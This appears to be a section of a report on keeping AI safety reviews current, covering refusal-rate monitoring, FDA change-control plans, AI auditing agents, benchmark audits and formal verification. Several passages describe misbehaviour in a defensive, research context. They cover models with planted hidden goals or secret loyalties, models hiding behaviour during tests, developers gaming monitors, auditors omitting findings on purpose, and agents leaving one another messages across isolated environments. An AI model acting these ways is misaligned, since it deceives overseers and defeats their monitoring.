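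The conditions for cancelling a finding are hard to get right. If every small software update cancels a finding, customers will soon ignore the cancellation notices. The auditor also has to hear about changes, so either the developer must be required to report them or someone has to watch for them.

Automated monitoring can detect some changes in a model between reviews. A monitor could send the same 1,000 dangerous requests to a model every day and count the refusals. If the model normally refuses 95% of them, chance alone will usually move the result by less than one and a half percentage points, so a fall to 90% would stand out the same day, but a fall to 94.5% would not. The monitor would also miss a new ability that none of its requests test, and a developer that recognised the requests could treat them specially. Monitoring can show that a finding is probably no longer valid, but someone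 still has to do the new review.

### Changes approved in advance

US medical regulators have a way to avoid some of those new reviews. A company that sells diagnostic software may want to retrain it as it collects more data, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the company can ask for permission for future changes when it first applies to sell the device:

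1. The company describes the specific changes it plans to make.
2. It writes a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the scores that an updated version must reach.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests deal with those risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and authorises both or neither.
5. The company later makes a planned change, follows the protocol and documents the result. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.

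The FDA also recommends that companies use the device's labelling to tell users about the plan and about changes that affect them. If a company departs from its plan, its device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover will probably need a new application.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly identifies as not having it). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to confirm that the update was no worse than the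 old version for particular patient groups.

Few companies used these plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The final guidance came out only in December of that year, so later figures may well be higher. The plans could save a lot of time. The median review took 162 days, so a company that wanted to update its software every three months could not wait for one each time.

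The FDA took more than five years to finalize its guidance on these plans, which are meant to help it keep up with software. It proposed the idea in April 2019, published draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, and issued the current version in August 2025. Companies can now use the plans without waiting for new rules.

A frontier developer could use something similar for routine changes. A reviewer might approve in advance any repair to the safeguards that withstands a fixed set of attacks, or any cheaper version of a model that scores no higher than the original on tests of dangerous abilities. The developer could then fix a jailbreak the same day, and customers would know that the old review still applied.

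The FDA's method would not work for a new frontier model, because it depends on the company knowing what will change and on a score that everyone accepts as good enough. Fibresolve still diagnoses the same disease after its update, but a new frontier model may do things its developer did not plan, and nobody has agreed what score would show that it is safe.

### Using AI to speed up review

Reviewers spend much of their time inventing situations, running a model through them and reading what it did, and AI can help with all of that. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated auditing, describes several existing systems, including Petri. In Petri, an AI auditor writes a scenario to test a researcher's suspicion, simulates the tools the model uses and holds a long conversation with the model. Anthropic used automated auditing agents when it tested Claude Opus 4 before release.

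AI could shorten reviews considerably. Suppose a review takes 45 days, and AI can do 30 days of that work ten times faster. The other 15 days, for things like negotiating access and interviewing staff, would not shrink, so the review would take 18 days. With a change every 60 days and no head start, coverage would rise from 25% to 70%.

Researchers test AI auditors by hiding a fault in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for this, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or having a secret geopolitical loyalty. An investigator agent did best with tools that only need the model's inputs and outputs, which is encouraging for outsiders, who often can't see a model's parameters.

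Audits can miss many problems. In a 2025 experiment by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, an investigator agent identified a model's hidden goal in only 13% of attempts. Combining the results of many separate investigations raised this to 42%. Current models would probably do better, but the agent had an advantage it would lack in real audits, because the researchers knew there was something to find.

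*ANCHOR* tests whether agents will help malicious users cause serious harm, which requires the auditor to play the malicious user. Existing auditors either refuse to do this or fail to get the harmful result, so they underestimate catastrophic risk. A careless reader could mistake an auditor's refusal for evidence that the model under test is safe.

False alarms are easier to count, at least for software. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source code and had independent security firms check most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved that rating. A reviewer can use these figures to judge how far to trust a reported flaw, but not to estimate how many flaws the model missed.

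AI can also check the tests. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used AI models to audit ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects. Different models were good at spotting different kinds of error, which suggests using several. The paper treats a missed defect as worse than a false alarm, because a person can check the evidence and dismiss a false alarm, but a faulty task can distort every result that depends on it. There may be defects that none of the models noticed.

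### Proofs about software

For ordinary software, AI can now sometimes replace a test with a mathematical proof. The proof covers every input within stated limits, whereas a test shows only that the program worked on the inputs somebody tried.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that 239 small test programs, which feed data into the libraries, will each finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of one kind of computer. Claude also repaired some bugs, and it found no proof for some other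 programs.

Such work used to be extremely slow. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) counts 200,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 per line of code. The reduction in effort is still huge even though the comparison makes Claude look somewhat better than it should, because the seL4 team proved that the system does what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it won't crash.

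Nobody has to trust Claude to get a proof right. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up. It is also easy to tell when a proof no longer holds. A developer can rerun the checker after changing the code, and if the old proof fails, somebody has to repair the proof or the code.

People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that this has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. A proof only shows that a model of the program meets a written specification, and either could be wrong. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on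 about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that readers must take on trust. That is only 0.4% of the total, but still a lot to read carefully. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", since such systems can still have bugs.

A proof about the code that runs an AI model does not show how the model will behave. A language model's code mostly multiplies very large tables of numbers. Proving that it multiplies them correctly would not show whether the model will help a terrorist, because that depends on billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand or can fully interpret.

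Specifying what to prove is a further obstacle, and better provers won't remove it. "The program never reads memory outside its own area" has an exact meaning, but "the model never gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon" depends on what the novice already knows, what counts as substantial and what happens later in a laboratory.

Proofs could still make frontier AI safer by covering the ordinary software around a model, such as the controls on who can copy the weights. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in this kind of software in OpenAI's monitoring system. A proof that isolated environments could not exchange data would have been very useful before OpenAI's agents started leaving one another messages, if its specification had covered the channel they used.

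### The case against AI checking AI

The proof checker is trustworthy because it is small and follows fixed rules, whereas an AI auditor is another large model that nobody fully understands. If the same company trained the auditor and the audited model on similar data, the auditor may overlook faults the two share. A model that hides its behaviour during tests might fool an AI auditor as easily as a human one, and an auditor with a hidden loyalty could leave out findings on purpose.

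Reviewers can reduce these dangers by using a model from a different developer as the auditor, planting known faults to measure how many it misses, and having people repeat a random sample of its work, as the engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Planted faults are a limited guide, however, because researchers can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

If an AI auditor reports a danger, a person can try to reproduce it without having to rely much on the AI. A clean result is even harder to rely on than one from human testers, because there may be nothing to check except a long record of ordinary conversations. Until researchers know how often AI auditors miss serious faults, a clean result from one should not count as permission to release a model.

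AI also speeds up the developers. If it halves both the time a review takes and the time between releases, and reviewers get no head start, the share of time with a current finding stays the same. Reviewers gain only if AI helps them more than it helps the companies they review, and the companies usually get the best models first.

Human attention then limits the whole process. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) reports that finding flaws is now easy to do in parallel, and that the bottleneck has moved to confirming, ranking and repairing them. By the time the security firms had checked the 1,752 flaws, Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 that it rated as high or critical severity, so people had checked about 28% of them.
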